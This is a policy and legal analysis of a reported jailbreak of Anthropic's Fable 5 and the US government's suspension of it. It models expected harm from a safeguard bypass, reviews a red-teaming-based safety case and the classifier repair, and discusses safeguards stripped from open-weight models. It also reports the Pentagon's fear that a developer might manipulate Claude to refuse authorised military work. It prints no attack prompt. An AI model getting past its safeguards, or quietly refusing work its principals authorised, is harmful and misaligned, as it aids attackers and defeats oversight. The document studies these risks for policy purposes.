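Suppose 200 criminal groups each attempt a certain kind of attack once a year. A tenth of them obtain the bypass, which raises their chance of success by two percentage points. Each successful attack does $50 million of damage.

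200 × 0.1 × 0.02 × $50 million = $20 million a year

In this example, 20 groups have the bypass and together carry out 0.4 extra successful attacks a year, or two every five years. The figures are invented, but changing them one at a time shows which ones affect the result most.

| Change | Calculation | Expected harm per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 200 × 0.1 × 0.02 × $50 million | $20 million |
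| No uplift | 200 × 0.1 × 0 × $50 million | $0 |
| Much greater damage | 200 × 0.1 × 0.02 × $10 billion | $4 billion |
| Every group gets the bypass | 200 × 1 × 0.02 × $50 million | $200 million |
| Much greater damage, tiny uplift | 200 × 0.1 × 0.0001 × $10 billion | $20 million |

Doubling any of the four numbers doubles the result, so officials should worry most about the numbers that could be wrong by a large factor. The number of attackers might be 100 or 400, which would halve or double the result. The damage could be 200 times greater if the target is a power grid instead of a mid-sized company, and the uplift could be zero, which would make the result zero.

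If the uplift is zero, the other three numbers don't matter. But a trial with 100 people in each group would almost certainly miss an uplift of one percentage point. In the example, an uplift that size would add $10 million a year in expected losses if each attack does $50 million of damage, and $2 billion a year if each does $10 billion. A finding of "no significant uplift" is therefore fairly reassuring about ordinary ransomware but not about an attack on a power grid.

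*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar formula that also includes how often each attacker tries. If each group in the example tried five times a year, the expected harm would be $100 million. Nine cybersecurity experts who made estimates for one of the scenarios disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities.

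Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet, and officials should be at least as careful with a quick calculation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion paper to *Toward Quantitative Modeling*, notes that there is very little data on actual harm from AI to check such estimates against. Biological weapons are a partial exception, because the lack of recent attacks limits how high a plausible estimate can be. The formula is mainly useful for finding which number two people disagree about when they disagree about a restriction.

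### Linking the effort of a jailbreak to risk

In the formula, attackers either have a bypass or they don't. In practice, safeguards often work by slowing attackers down. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how to use that delay to estimate harm. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. This one is for a hypothetical developer whose model could help novices do something very harmful.

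The developer first pays red-teamers to get answers to a set of dangerous requests, and records how long they take. It then assumes that an attacker who faces safeguards makes the same progress as one who doesn't, only later:

p_safe(r/Q + E(r)) = p_open(r/Q)

Here p is the chance of success after a given amount of working time, with safeguards (p_safe) or without them (p_open). The attacker makes r dangerous requests at a rate of Q a day, and E(r) is the time spent getting past the safeguards.

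Suppose an attacker needs answers to 200 requests and makes ten a day. Without safeguards, this takes 20 days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 40 days, the attacker needs 60. A universal jailbreak that takes one day to learn would cut the total to 21. Someone willing to spend a month on the project, but not two, would now get all 200 answers.

The developer then estimates the yearly risk:

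R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the number of attempts per year, and D is the damage from each success. The integral averages the chance of success over f(t), which describes how long different attackers are willing to work. Subtracting the risk that would exist without the model gives the harm the model adds.

If that estimate is on course to exceed the developer's limit, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak appearing suddenly. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the limit, so responding within a month was fast enough.

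Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and warn that very cautious estimates could lead to "crying wolf". Their model covers only novices who have less than $30,000 and spend over two weeks on an attempt. That might describe an amateur trying to make a pathogen, but not the criminals in Anthropic's September report who stole data from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. They accept that a month would be too slow for harms that take only a few days.

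Officials can compare how long attackers need to turn a jailbreak into serious harm with how long the developer needs to fix it. If attackers need three months and the developer needs three weeks, officials have little reason to shut the model down while the developer fixes it.

### The case for acting on potential alone

The export lawyer Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, calls a fast, sweeping suspension "the conservative move". On this view, the government should stop the export first and argue about the technical details later, because some damage is irreversible, a working prompt can spread around the world in hours, and evidence of an attack may take months to come out.

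American officials described the danger as severe. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". On the day the controls ended, CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

The numbers partly support this argument. If the prompt became public and all 200 groups got it, the expected harm would rise from $20 million a year to $200 million. Severity matters even more. Suppose officials think an attack would most likely do $50 million of damage, but give a 5% chance that the bypass opens the way to attacks that do $10 billion:

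0.95 × $20 million + 0.05 × $4 billion = $219 million a year

Over 90% of that total comes from the unlikely case, so it is reasonable to take an unlikely disaster seriously. But the answer depends almost entirely on the 5% figure. If the right figure were 0.05%, the total would be about $22 million. Officials who rely on the severe case should be able to justify their figure, ideally with evidence that a tester used the bypass to get the model through a difficult step of such an attack.

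Officials must also count the restriction's cost. Anthropic wrote in June that the order recalled a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". If 100 million users each lost one dollar's worth of use in a month, a month's withdrawal would cost $100 million. It would prevent about $1.7 million of harm in the original example, $18 million with the 5% chance of disaster, and $333 million if officials were sure that each attack would do $10 billion of damage. Withdrawal would be worth the cost only in the last case. A lesser measure that cost $5 million a month and stopped most of the attacks would be worthwhile in the second case too.

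In these sums, one loss of $10 billion counts the same as 200 losses of $50 million. A government may reasonably disagree, because society recovers more easily from many small losses than from a long blackout. It could count the larger loss at two or three times its dollar value, but it should do so for every model, not only the one it is currently worried about.

### The case against

Measuring uplift greatly weakens the objection that every capable model would qualify for a restriction, because most jailbreaks of most models would score close to zero. The objection is a good one when officials ban a model on the basis of a frightening scenario without estimating uplift, since all capable models have jailbreaks and anyone can imagine a $10 billion attack.

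Defenders also lose a tool. Moussouris argued that the June order harmed defence "while doing nothing to impede attackers". The formula leaves out this loss, but officials can add it easily. If a withdrawal prevents 0.4 attacks a year, but security teams needed the model to stop one attack a year, the net result is 0.6 more attacks a year, at a cost of $30 million. Officials should compare what defenders can do with the model to what they could do with their remaining tools, just as they do for attackers. Anthropic's customers, for example, still had Opus 4.8, which could do some of what Fable 5 did.

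Attackers may switch to another model. If testers measured uplift against the models that attackers would switch to, the formula already accounts for this, so officials should not adjust for it again. But the uplift will shrink as other models improve. Moussouris predicted in June that many foreign and open-weight systems would match Fable and Mythos within months.

She may have been roughly right. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, says that in September an American developer examined the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. The developer found that the model could build complete exploits by itself about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Mythos 5 is newer than Mythos Preview, so it may still have been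 ahead of Zhipu's model.

If an effective restriction in June had kept abilities of this kind from attackers until September, the delay of about three months would have been worth about $1 billion in the $10 billion example. An essay in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that denying rivals access to AI keeps the United States ahead. Even if the essay is right about the longer term, three months can be valuable if defenders use them to repair their systems. The June shutdown also took the models away from defenders, so it wasted much of the delay it might have achieved.

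### From repair to withdrawal

A government that has found a real risk can choose among several measures. The table lists them from mildest to most severe.

| Measure | Effect on users | Evidence it would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repair | The reported technique stops working | Someone has reproduced the bypass, and the output is something the safeguards should block |
| Wider classifiers | The system refuses more requests of that general kind | Variants of the technique also work, or a proper repair will take time |
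| Identity checks | Only verified people can use the risky functions | The output is dangerous mainly in the wrong hands, and the checks would keep out likely attackers |
| Limited access | Only approved organisations can use the model | The bypass gives large uplift over rival tools, the possible damage is severe, and no repair will be ready in time |
| Withdrawal | Nobody can use the model | The same, plus a reason to think that access for approved organisations would still be too dangerous |

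CNAS proposes a similar order and would match the response to its four measures of severity. It adds that the government can protect the likely targets. If a jailbreak makes attacks on hospitals easier, helping hospitals patch their systems reduces the risk from that model and all others.

*Deployment Corrections* (2023), an early paper on how developers should respond to dangerous behaviour after release, lists some useful measures between these levels. A developer can limit how many requests each user sends, stop the model from using outside tools, or restrict how long it works on its own. A cap on requests would greatly slow an automated attack that takes thousands of steps, but it would do almost nothing to stop someone who needs a single dangerous answer.

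The paper also recommends that developers be able to keep a list of approved users who retain access when everyone else loses it. In one of its scenarios, a company cuts the number of prompts per hour for all customers except some in areas such as emergency services and energy. Such a list has to exist before the emergency, and Anthropic already had one in June because the government had approved 111 organisations for Project Glasswing.

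Identity checks reduce the share of attackers who can use the bypass. If they cut it from 10% to 1%, the expected harm in the original example falls from $20 million to $2 million. They work less well if attackers steal accounts, as several did in the cases Anthropic described in September. Ordinary users also lose some privacy. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British security think tank RUSI, says there are reasonable arguments for giving different users different levels of access, but asks who sets the levels, whether the criteria are public, and what someone can do after a refusal.

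The choice of measure should depend on how quickly it can take effect as well as how severe the jailbreak is. A developer can withdraw a model in hours, but may need weeks to train a new classifier. For a very dangerous jailbreak, the best response might therefore be to withdraw the model for a few days, then allow access only to approved organisations until it is repaired.

### The Fable 5 repair

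Anthropic eventually dealt with the jailbreak Amazon reported through a repair, the mildest measure in the table. It trained a new classifier to detect the reported behaviour. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

If every attacker in the original example relied on that exact technique and tried it once, a 99% block rate would cut expected harm from $20 million to $200,000. But if half could find a variant the new classifier missed, expected harm would still be about $10 million. A retest therefore has to include variants, and Anthropic has not said how many it tried.

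Anthropic reports that CAISI judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. This is some reassurance about the model that went back on sale, but it gives little indication of how much the repair improved the safeguards.

The new classifier also refuses more harmless requests, especially in routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no figure for the increase. On a service that handled ten million coding requests a day, a rise of one percentage point would send another 100,000 a day to the weaker model. That is a real drawback, but a far smaller one than having no Fable 5 at all.

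The repair could not have been finished before the shutdown. The shutdown order arrived the day after Amazon's findings reached the White House, and the repaired model was not back on sale until 1 July.

Anthropic says it can adjust the size of the safety margin, so it could perhaps have made the existing classifiers stricter while it trained a new one. Amazon's requests looked much like ordinary programming work, so this would probably have blocked a lot of legitimate coding, but users would still have had Fable 5 for everything else.

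Whether Anthropic would have agreed to this is unclear, because the two sides still dispute whether it refused to fix the problem.

Waiting 19 days for the repair would have cost about $1 million in the original example and over $200 million in the $10 billion one. Shutting the model down first therefore makes sense only if officials had good reason to think that the bypass unlocked something close to Mythos's full abilities. If they did, and Anthropic refused every interim measure, a short suspension was defensible, but neither condition has been established. Sources told Axios that fast-moving technology and clashing personalities had led to "a blunt instrument being hastily deployed instead of a scalpel".

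### Emergency orders and lasting ones

In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi thinks that Amazon had not found a jailbreak, but he also thinks the White House needs the power to take a model like Fable offline. He would give officials some deference when they declare an emergency, and then look at the facts. This seems right, provided the order ends if the facts don't support it.

At $100 million a month, a mistaken withdrawal costs about $46 million over two weeks and $1.2 billion over a year. Two weeks is enough time to rerun the bypass, try it on rival models, and test it on a few tasks where the most capable models do much better than the rest. A two-week emergency order can rest on less evidence than a longer one because a mistake costs less and officials can use the time to find out whether they made one.

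A government should be able to issue an emergency order if a government tester has reproduced the bypass once, the output looks dangerous to an expert, and the developer has no interim fix. The order should expire on a fixed date, require the developer to preserve its logs, and list the tests that officials will run before then.

A lasting order should require the results of those tests. Officials would have to show that the model lets attackers do more than they could with the tools they would still have, explain why milder measures would not be enough, and estimate what defenders would lose. Europe's courts similarly require that scientific data adequately support a precautionary ban.

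Lutnick's June order relied on the kind of evidence used for an emergency order, but it had no expiry date, like a lasting one. Officials named no tests. The order ended after 18 days because the two sides reached an agreement.

### Restricting the wrong people

Even when the evidence of danger is good, a restriction can fail because it applies to the wrong people. The June order restricted users by nationality, although any criminal, American or foreign, could have used the jailbreak. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that Anthropic did not ask users their nationality when they registered, that a cheap commercial service can disguise a user's location, and that nothing in the order stopped an American from passing the model's answers to a foreigner.

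Suppose 150 of the 200 groups are foreign, and two thirds of those find a way around the rule. The rule then stops 50 groups, which cuts the expected harm by a quarter, from $20 million to $15 million, but every honest foreign customer also loses access.

The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka calls it ironic that Anthropic's lack of nationality data made the order's effects so broad. If developers respond by requiring passports from all users, future orders could be narrower, but millions of people would have to give up personal information so that a government could later exclude some of them.

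The order also barred Anthropic's own foreign employees. If their absence delayed the repair, barring them increased the risk the order was supposed to reduce. Lutnick exempted them on 26 June, but he could probably have done so on 12 June, because the exemption needed no lengthy vetting of outsiders.

Commerce did not restrict rival models, which made sense only if the jailbreak exposed abilities that those models lacked. Anthropic claims it did not. If so, attackers lost no abilities when Fable 5 became unavailable. The uplift test therefore decides both whether the danger was real and whether it was fair to single out Anthropic, although judges may treat these as separate legal questions.

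### Open-weight models

None of the measures in the table works well for a model whose weights are already public. The developer cannot repair a copy on someone else's computer, check who is using it, or switch it off. The House Homeland Security Committee says anyone can remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars of computing. In the formula, the share of capable attackers who can get past the safeguards rises to nearly 100%, which raises the original $20 million to about $200 million.

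The committee's joint report with the House Select Committee on China, published on 20 November 2026, is mainly about American companies that use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap and good. Its examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The Republican chairs of the two committees compare these models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress later had to pay $5 billion to remove from American networks. They argue that AI models are even harder to remove, because someone can download, adapt and rename one, then build it into another product without disclosing its origin.

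*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes a report warning that removing the models later would take years and cost billions. The report recommends keeping them out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. This restriction would help if the danger is that a Chinese model leaks an American agency's data or writes insecure code for it. It would not stop a criminal from using the same model to attack the agency, since the criminal doesn't need a federal contract to use it.

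The report also describes attacks of that second kind. In late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. According to public reports cited by the committee, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China, powered by a DeepSeek model. The attacks are a serious warning about what attackers can do with models that nobody can switch off. But to estimate uplift, investigators would also need to know whether the attacker could have done the same with other tools.

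Some American officials want to go further. Lawfare reports that Bessent has described sanctions as "on the table". Lawfare also mentions a proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations have signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Rules for hosting companies could affect attackers who cannot afford the hardware to run a large model themselves, but would not affect a well-funded group that has its own machines or rents them in a country without such rules.

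In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risk if governments apply them at the right points. The best point is before a model is published. A government with authority over the developer could require tests with the model's refusals removed, since attackers will remove them. The US government has no such authority over Zhipu. It cannot recall the company's current model, but it might delay the next one by limiting Zhipu's access to American chips.

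After publication, the government can mostly reduce only the last two numbers in the formula. It can make attacks less likely to succeed by helping organisations fix their software, and limit the damage by making sure banks and hospitals have working backups.

A government that restricts a closed model should expect some of its users, honest and dishonest, to move to models that nobody monitors. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) says the committees were examining how to keep American defenders from having to choose between expensive or restricted American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. RUSI thinks restrictions like the June order may also push other countries towards open-weight models.

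### When to lift a restriction

When Lutnick lifted the June controls, he relied in his letter on Anthropic's commitments. In his public announcement, quoted by Fox Business, he cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models. Neither reason specifies a test result that Anthropic had to achieve, so another developer under a similar order could not tell from them how good its repair would have to be.

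An order should state from the start what would end it. If the problem is a bypass, independent testers could choose a set of dangerous tasks in advance, then try the original technique and several variants on the repaired model. If 300 independent attempts by skilled testers all fail, attempts of that kind probably succeed less than about 1% of the time.

A restriction should also end once it no longer prevents harm, either because attackers can get the same help from rival models or because the likely targets have fixed the flaws the model could exploit. If rival models are the reason, officials may need to replace the restriction with a rule covering all such models.

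Officials can lift a restriction in stages. They can restore access first to hospitals, banks and security companies, as Commerce began to do with Mythos 5, and then to the public after the repair passes its tests. They should be careful about adding conditions unrelated to the bypass. Cooperation on future models may be valuable, but if it is a condition for lifting the order, a developer could fix the bypass completely and still be unable to sell its model.

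Lutnick was sensible, in principle, to reserve the power to restore controls, since someone may find a worse jailbreak the following week. It would be fairer to name the circumstances that would trigger their return, such as a new bypass that independent testers have reproduced and that gives attackers substantially more help than rival models do.

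## Giving reasons and defending the finding in court

A developer or customer that loses access to a model can ask a judge to overturn the restriction. How much evidence the judge examines depends on the legal power behind the restriction, and may be very little for export controls. Officials still have good reason to write down their findings before they act, because the developer may know something that would change their minds.

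### What the record should hold

US courts normally judge an agency by the reasons it gave when it acted, not by better ones its lawyers find later. The rule goes back to a 1943 Supreme Court case, *SEC v. Chenery*. A record that officials assemble after announcing a decision is therefore weak support for it.

President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth announced measures against Anthropic on social media on 27 February 2026. The government's whole rationale for calling the company a supply-chain risk was a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin ruled largely for Anthropic in that order. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who wrote the memorandum, warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic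 gave evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version first. The government did not dispute this evidence and stopped relying on Michael's warning. Lin concluded that Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake before the government acted.

Officials could easily make a similar mistake about a jailbreak. In June, the government and Anthropic disagreed about whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done, a question a developer can help answer. Anthropic published its answer on the evening of the order, so hearing it first would have delayed the order by a few hours. Officials could then have checked the answer by running the same comparison themselves.

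A record of a jailbreak finding should have at least these parts:

| Part | Contents |
| --- | --- |
| Legal test | The provision officials used and a finding on each thing it requires. Under section 744.22, this includes which military-intelligence body might get the model, and how |
| Evidence | Test results, including those that count against a restriction, with the date, the model version and the testers' names |
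| Developer's reply | The developer's technical objections and an answer to each |
| Alternatives | The milder measures officials considered and why each would fail |
| Secret evidence | A summary that the developer can read and answer |

Officials can easily fill in the fourth row with a stock phrase. The supply-chain law that Lin applied, 10 U.S.C. 3252, allows a designation only if the Secretary determines in writing that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Hegseth signed a statement saying so, but Lin found no discussion of any such measure in the record. For Fable 5, officials would have had to explain why stricter classifiers, or a few days' pause for the riskiest functions, would not have been enough.

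The record should also show who assessed the risk. Pentagon rules give that job to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who did it instead, was in charge of research and engineering and was negotiating the disputed contract with Anthropic. A jailbreak finding would have a similar weakness if the only assessor were an agency that already wanted the model restricted. The NSA could properly have supplied evidence, but someone else should have checked it because the agency had reportedly pressed for controls before Fable 5 came out. UK AISI was an obvious candidate, but The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the order cut off the institute's access while it was still evaluating the models.

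Some evidence has to stay secret. Officials may know from an informant that a foreign intelligence service has the bypass, and publishing the details could expose the informant. They have much less reason to keep the technical evidence from the developer, which needs the jailbreak prompt to fix the model.

A good unclassified summary gives the developer specific claims it can test. Suppose officials wrote that a government team had used the bypass in 40 sessions, that Fable 5 had written working exploits in 31 of them, and that three named rival models had failed on the same flaws. Anthropic could run the rival models on those flaws and report whether they failed again. If officials wrote only that the model posed an unacceptable risk, Anthropic could disagree but would have no specific results to check.

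### How far a court can look at an export-control order

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a company can ask a court to check whether an agency had enough evidence for its decision and explained it sensibly. This applies to most agency decisions, but Congress exempted almost everything the Commerce Department does under the Export Control Reform Act.

*Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (Katsas, 2022), a decision of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, explains how little judicial review is left. The Commerce Department had put Changji, a spinning mill in China's Xinjiang region, on a list of companies that generally may not receive American exports. It said that Changji used forced labour, which the company denied. Commerce's own regulation requires "specific and articulable facts" for a listing, and Changji argued that the department had given none.

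The court did not examine whether Changji used forced labour. Without ordinary review, the company could argue only that Commerce had acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond its powers. To win such a claim, a company must show three things:

1. Congress ruled out court review only by implication, not expressly.
2. The company has no other way to get its claim under the statute reviewed.
3. The agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a specific prohibition in the statute that is "clear and mandatory".

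Katsas compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football, and wrote that they gave judges "no occasion to flyspeck an order's factual findings". Eleven days earlier, Millett (2022) had applied the same strict standard to the Commerce Department in a case about FedEx. The Supreme Court repeated the football comparison in a 2025 case about nuclear waste.

A developer could therefore prove that officials were wrong about what a jailbreak unlocked and still lose. Anthropic's comparison tests were its best evidence against the June order, but they would have been almost irrelevant to an *ultra vires* claim.

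Its legal arguments would also have been harder to win than they look. The most promising is that section 4817 allows interim controls only on technology that an interagency process has already identified. A judge might accept this as a clear limit. But when Changji argued that Commerce had gone beyond the purposes in one section of the Act, the court pointed to another section, which lets the Secretary take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the law. Commerce would surely cite that section again.

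The argument that answering a prompt is not an export relies mostly on Commerce's regulations, and the court doubted that an agency acts *ultra vires* when it breaks its own rules. A challenger would do better to rely on the Act's own definition of "export". Pointing out that Congress was still considering the Remote Access Security Act would not help much either, because the court gave no weight to a similar argument that Changji made from a pending bill.

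Katsas did not rule on any constitutional question. Changji had claimed a violation of due process, the right to fair procedure, but did not rely on that claim when it requested an injunction. A constitutional claim is therefore the most realistic way to get a judge to look at the evidence behind an export-control order. Anthropic would be better placed to bring one than Changji was, because foreign companies without a presence in the United States generally have no constitutional rights there.

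The supply-chain laws are much more open to court review. Under one of them, a company can challenge a designation directly in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of receiving notice (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). In 2026 Anthropic could therefore get a court to examine the Pentagon's reasons for refusing to buy its models, but it would have struggled to get the same review of Commerce's reasons for cutting off its customers.

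### When courts accept predictions of harm

Five earlier cases show what judges do with security evidence when they can look at it.

| Case | Restriction | Government's evidence | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) | A ban on helping listed terrorist groups, even with training in peaceful methods | Findings by Congress and a State Department statement that any help frees resources for violence | Upheld by the Supreme Court |
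| *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) | An order to a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farm projects near a US Navy site | Partly classified, and the company saw none of it beforehand | Unfair procedure, according to the D.C. Circuit |
| *US WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump* (2020) | An effective ban on a Chinese messaging app | Much about China in general, little about WeChat | Blocked by a California judge |
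| *Xiaomi v. Department of Defense* (2021) | A ban on American investment in a Chinese phone maker | An award to its founder, and its investment in 5G and AI | Blocked by a Washington judge |
| *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) | A law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the US market | China's record of collecting data on Americans, and its legal power over the owner | Upheld by the Supreme Court |

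The government won *Holder* and *TikTok* on predictions of harm. Nobody had shown that teaching a banned group to petition the United Nations had led to an attack, or that China had used TikTok's data to blackmail an American. The Supreme Court accepted that both could happen, and thought it would be unreasonable to demand hard proof when the government was trying to prevent future harm.

In both cases, Congress had considered the danger and passed a law. TikTok had also spent years negotiating with officials over safeguards, so the government could explain why it had found milder measures inadequate. A few officials produced the June order in about a day.

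The Pentagon lost the *Xiaomi* case on a claim about the present, that the company belonged on a list of businesses tied to the Chinese military. A judge could check whether the evidence supported that claim. The Pentagon had cited an award to Xiaomi's founder and the company's investment in 5G and AI, but hundreds of other business leaders had received the same award, and many ordinary technology companies invest in 5G and AI. The Pentagon dropped the designation two months after the ruling.

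In the WeChat case, the judge accepted that China posed a real threat but found little evidence that banning the app for everyone in the United States would reduce it. The government could have kept WeChat off officials' phones instead, as Australia had done.

Judges are fairly willing to accept a prediction about what a foreign adversary may do, but they are more likely to ask for proof of a fact that someone can check today. A finding about a jailbreak usually contains both. A court would probably accept the prediction that "Russian intelligence may try to use Fable 5" without evidence of an actual attempt. But testers can check in a few days whether "this bypass unlocks abilities that other models lack", so a court that can review the evidence at all will probably ask for the results.

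This pattern is only a rough guide. Xiaomi had ordinary administrative review, which Anthropic would not have against an export-control order. The judge in the WeChat case decided only whether to suspend the ban while the case continued, and the government withdrew the ban before any final ruling.

Ralls won because the D.C. Circuit held that the company should have had notice, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply. The court did not question President Obama's view that the wind farms were a security risk. In August 2026, it applied the same procedural principle to Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company. Lin summarises these cases as allowing the government to skip advance notice if it shows a particular need for urgency. For example, a terrorist group that knows the government is about to freeze its bank account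 will empty the account first.

That exception seems unlikely to apply to a jailbreak the developer already knows about. Giving Anthropic the unclassified findings would not have helped an attacker. Officials could reasonably have set a deadline of hours instead of weeks, since every extra day gave attackers more time to find the bypass.

Anthropic would still have had to show that the June order took away something the Constitution protects. Ralls could point to property it had already bought. The government would reply that nobody has a right to export, and the Supreme Court has said since 1904 that there is no vested right to trade with foreign nations. Anthropic's best answer would be that the order, in practice, also closed its American business in the two models.

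Winning on procedure might not have brought Fable 5 back. In Hesai's case, the court sent the decision back to the Pentagon but left the label in place in the meantime. Lin cancelled Anthropic's designation outright because she found that the Pentagon had also misapplied the law and that cancelling the designation would not harm national security.

### The two supply-chain rulings

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. Judge Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 was illegal. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 to uphold the other designation, which the Pentagon made under a 2018 law codified at 41 U.S.C. 4713.

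Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it from doing work that the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes the phrase "ample support". The majority also held that Hegseth had not exceeded any limit in the 2018 law or the Constitution. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fitted the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

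The two definitions differ, which may partly explain why the courts disagreed. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin took this to mean covert acts, and thought a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on its contract terms. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product. An American company that quietly trained a model to refuse certain military tasks would fit that wording much more easily.

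The judges also differed over how much evidence the government needs to act on a fear. Lin looked for an "articulable basis" to suspect that Anthropic would sabotage its models, and found none. The D.C. Circuit had signalled more deference to the government in April, when it refused to suspend the designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's choice of AI suppliers during an active conflict.

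The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, supported the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit. The institute argued that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology is an operational risk even if the supplier does not intend sabotage. This is sensible in general, because an army that relies on one company's model has a problem if the company changes it. But on the evidence before Lin, Anthropic could not change an installed model, and the Pentagon decided whether to install the next one.

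Anthropic's lawyer argued at the May hearing that the Pentagon could also have stopped buying from the company, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Both sides agreed that the Pentagon was free to do so.

Both decisions are still open to challenge. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and by mid-November the court had not ruled. Axios, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), expected the government to appeal Lin's ruling. A week after that ruling, Michael said that Anthropic was still a designated supply-chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). He could say so because Lin's ruling did not cover the designation under the 2018 law.

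Both cases concerned what the government and its contractors buy, and neither involved a jailbreak. A government has more freedom to choose its own suppliers than to decide what everyone else may use. Officials defending a restriction on public use could cite the September ruling to argue that a reasonable fear is enough, but a judge might require more when millions of other customers would lose the product.

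### How motive affects a finding

The Constitution forbids the government to punish a company for criticising it. Lin found that Anthropic's public statements were protected speech, that the government's measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the statements were a substantial motive for the measures. The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same measures even if Anthropic had not made the statements, not just that it could have.

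The evidence of motive was unusually direct. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" when he announced the designation. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the company's risk level had risen partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Days earlier, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude, which implied that the company was essential to national security. The day after the formal designation, Michael told Amodei by email that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

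The government argued that it would not have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish Anthropic for its speech. Lin thought the emails showed the reverse, because officials do not usually seek a contract with a company they believe is a saboteur.

Hostile remarks do not always invalidate a decision. Earlier in 2026, another appeals court upheld an executive order despite hostile remarks in its accompanying talking points, because the order had genuine security grounds and the government would have issued it anyway.

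A claim that the June order was retaliation would probably have been weaker than the one Lin upheld. Amazon's report gave officials a reason to act that was unrelated to Anthropic's opinions, and reporters who saw Lutnick's letter did not describe any complaint about the company's public statements. Anthropic could still have pointed to Hegseth's post and to the breadth of the order.

Officials' motives do not change how dangerous a jailbreak is. If tests had shown that the bypass exposed Mythos's full abilities, the danger would have been real even if every official involved disliked Anthropic. Officials can also be sincere but wrong about what a model can do. Motive matters most for claims that nobody outside the government can check. Judges defer to officials on secret evidence because they assume the officials are judging security honestly, and proof of another purpose undermines that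 assumption.

### Whether a model's answers are protected speech

Lin's ruling protected what Amodei and his company said in public about weapons and surveillance. She did not decide whether Claude's own answers are speech, a question that may matter more in a jailbreak case. If the answers are protected, a judge has to ask whether the restriction goes further than necessary, which means examining the evidence that Congress otherwise kept out of court.

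The closest precedent on export controls is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student in California, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. Export rules treated such programs as controlled items, so he needed a licence. In 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled 2–1 in his favour. It held that source code can be speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. It found the licensing system unconstitutional because officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and applicants could not get meaningful review in court.

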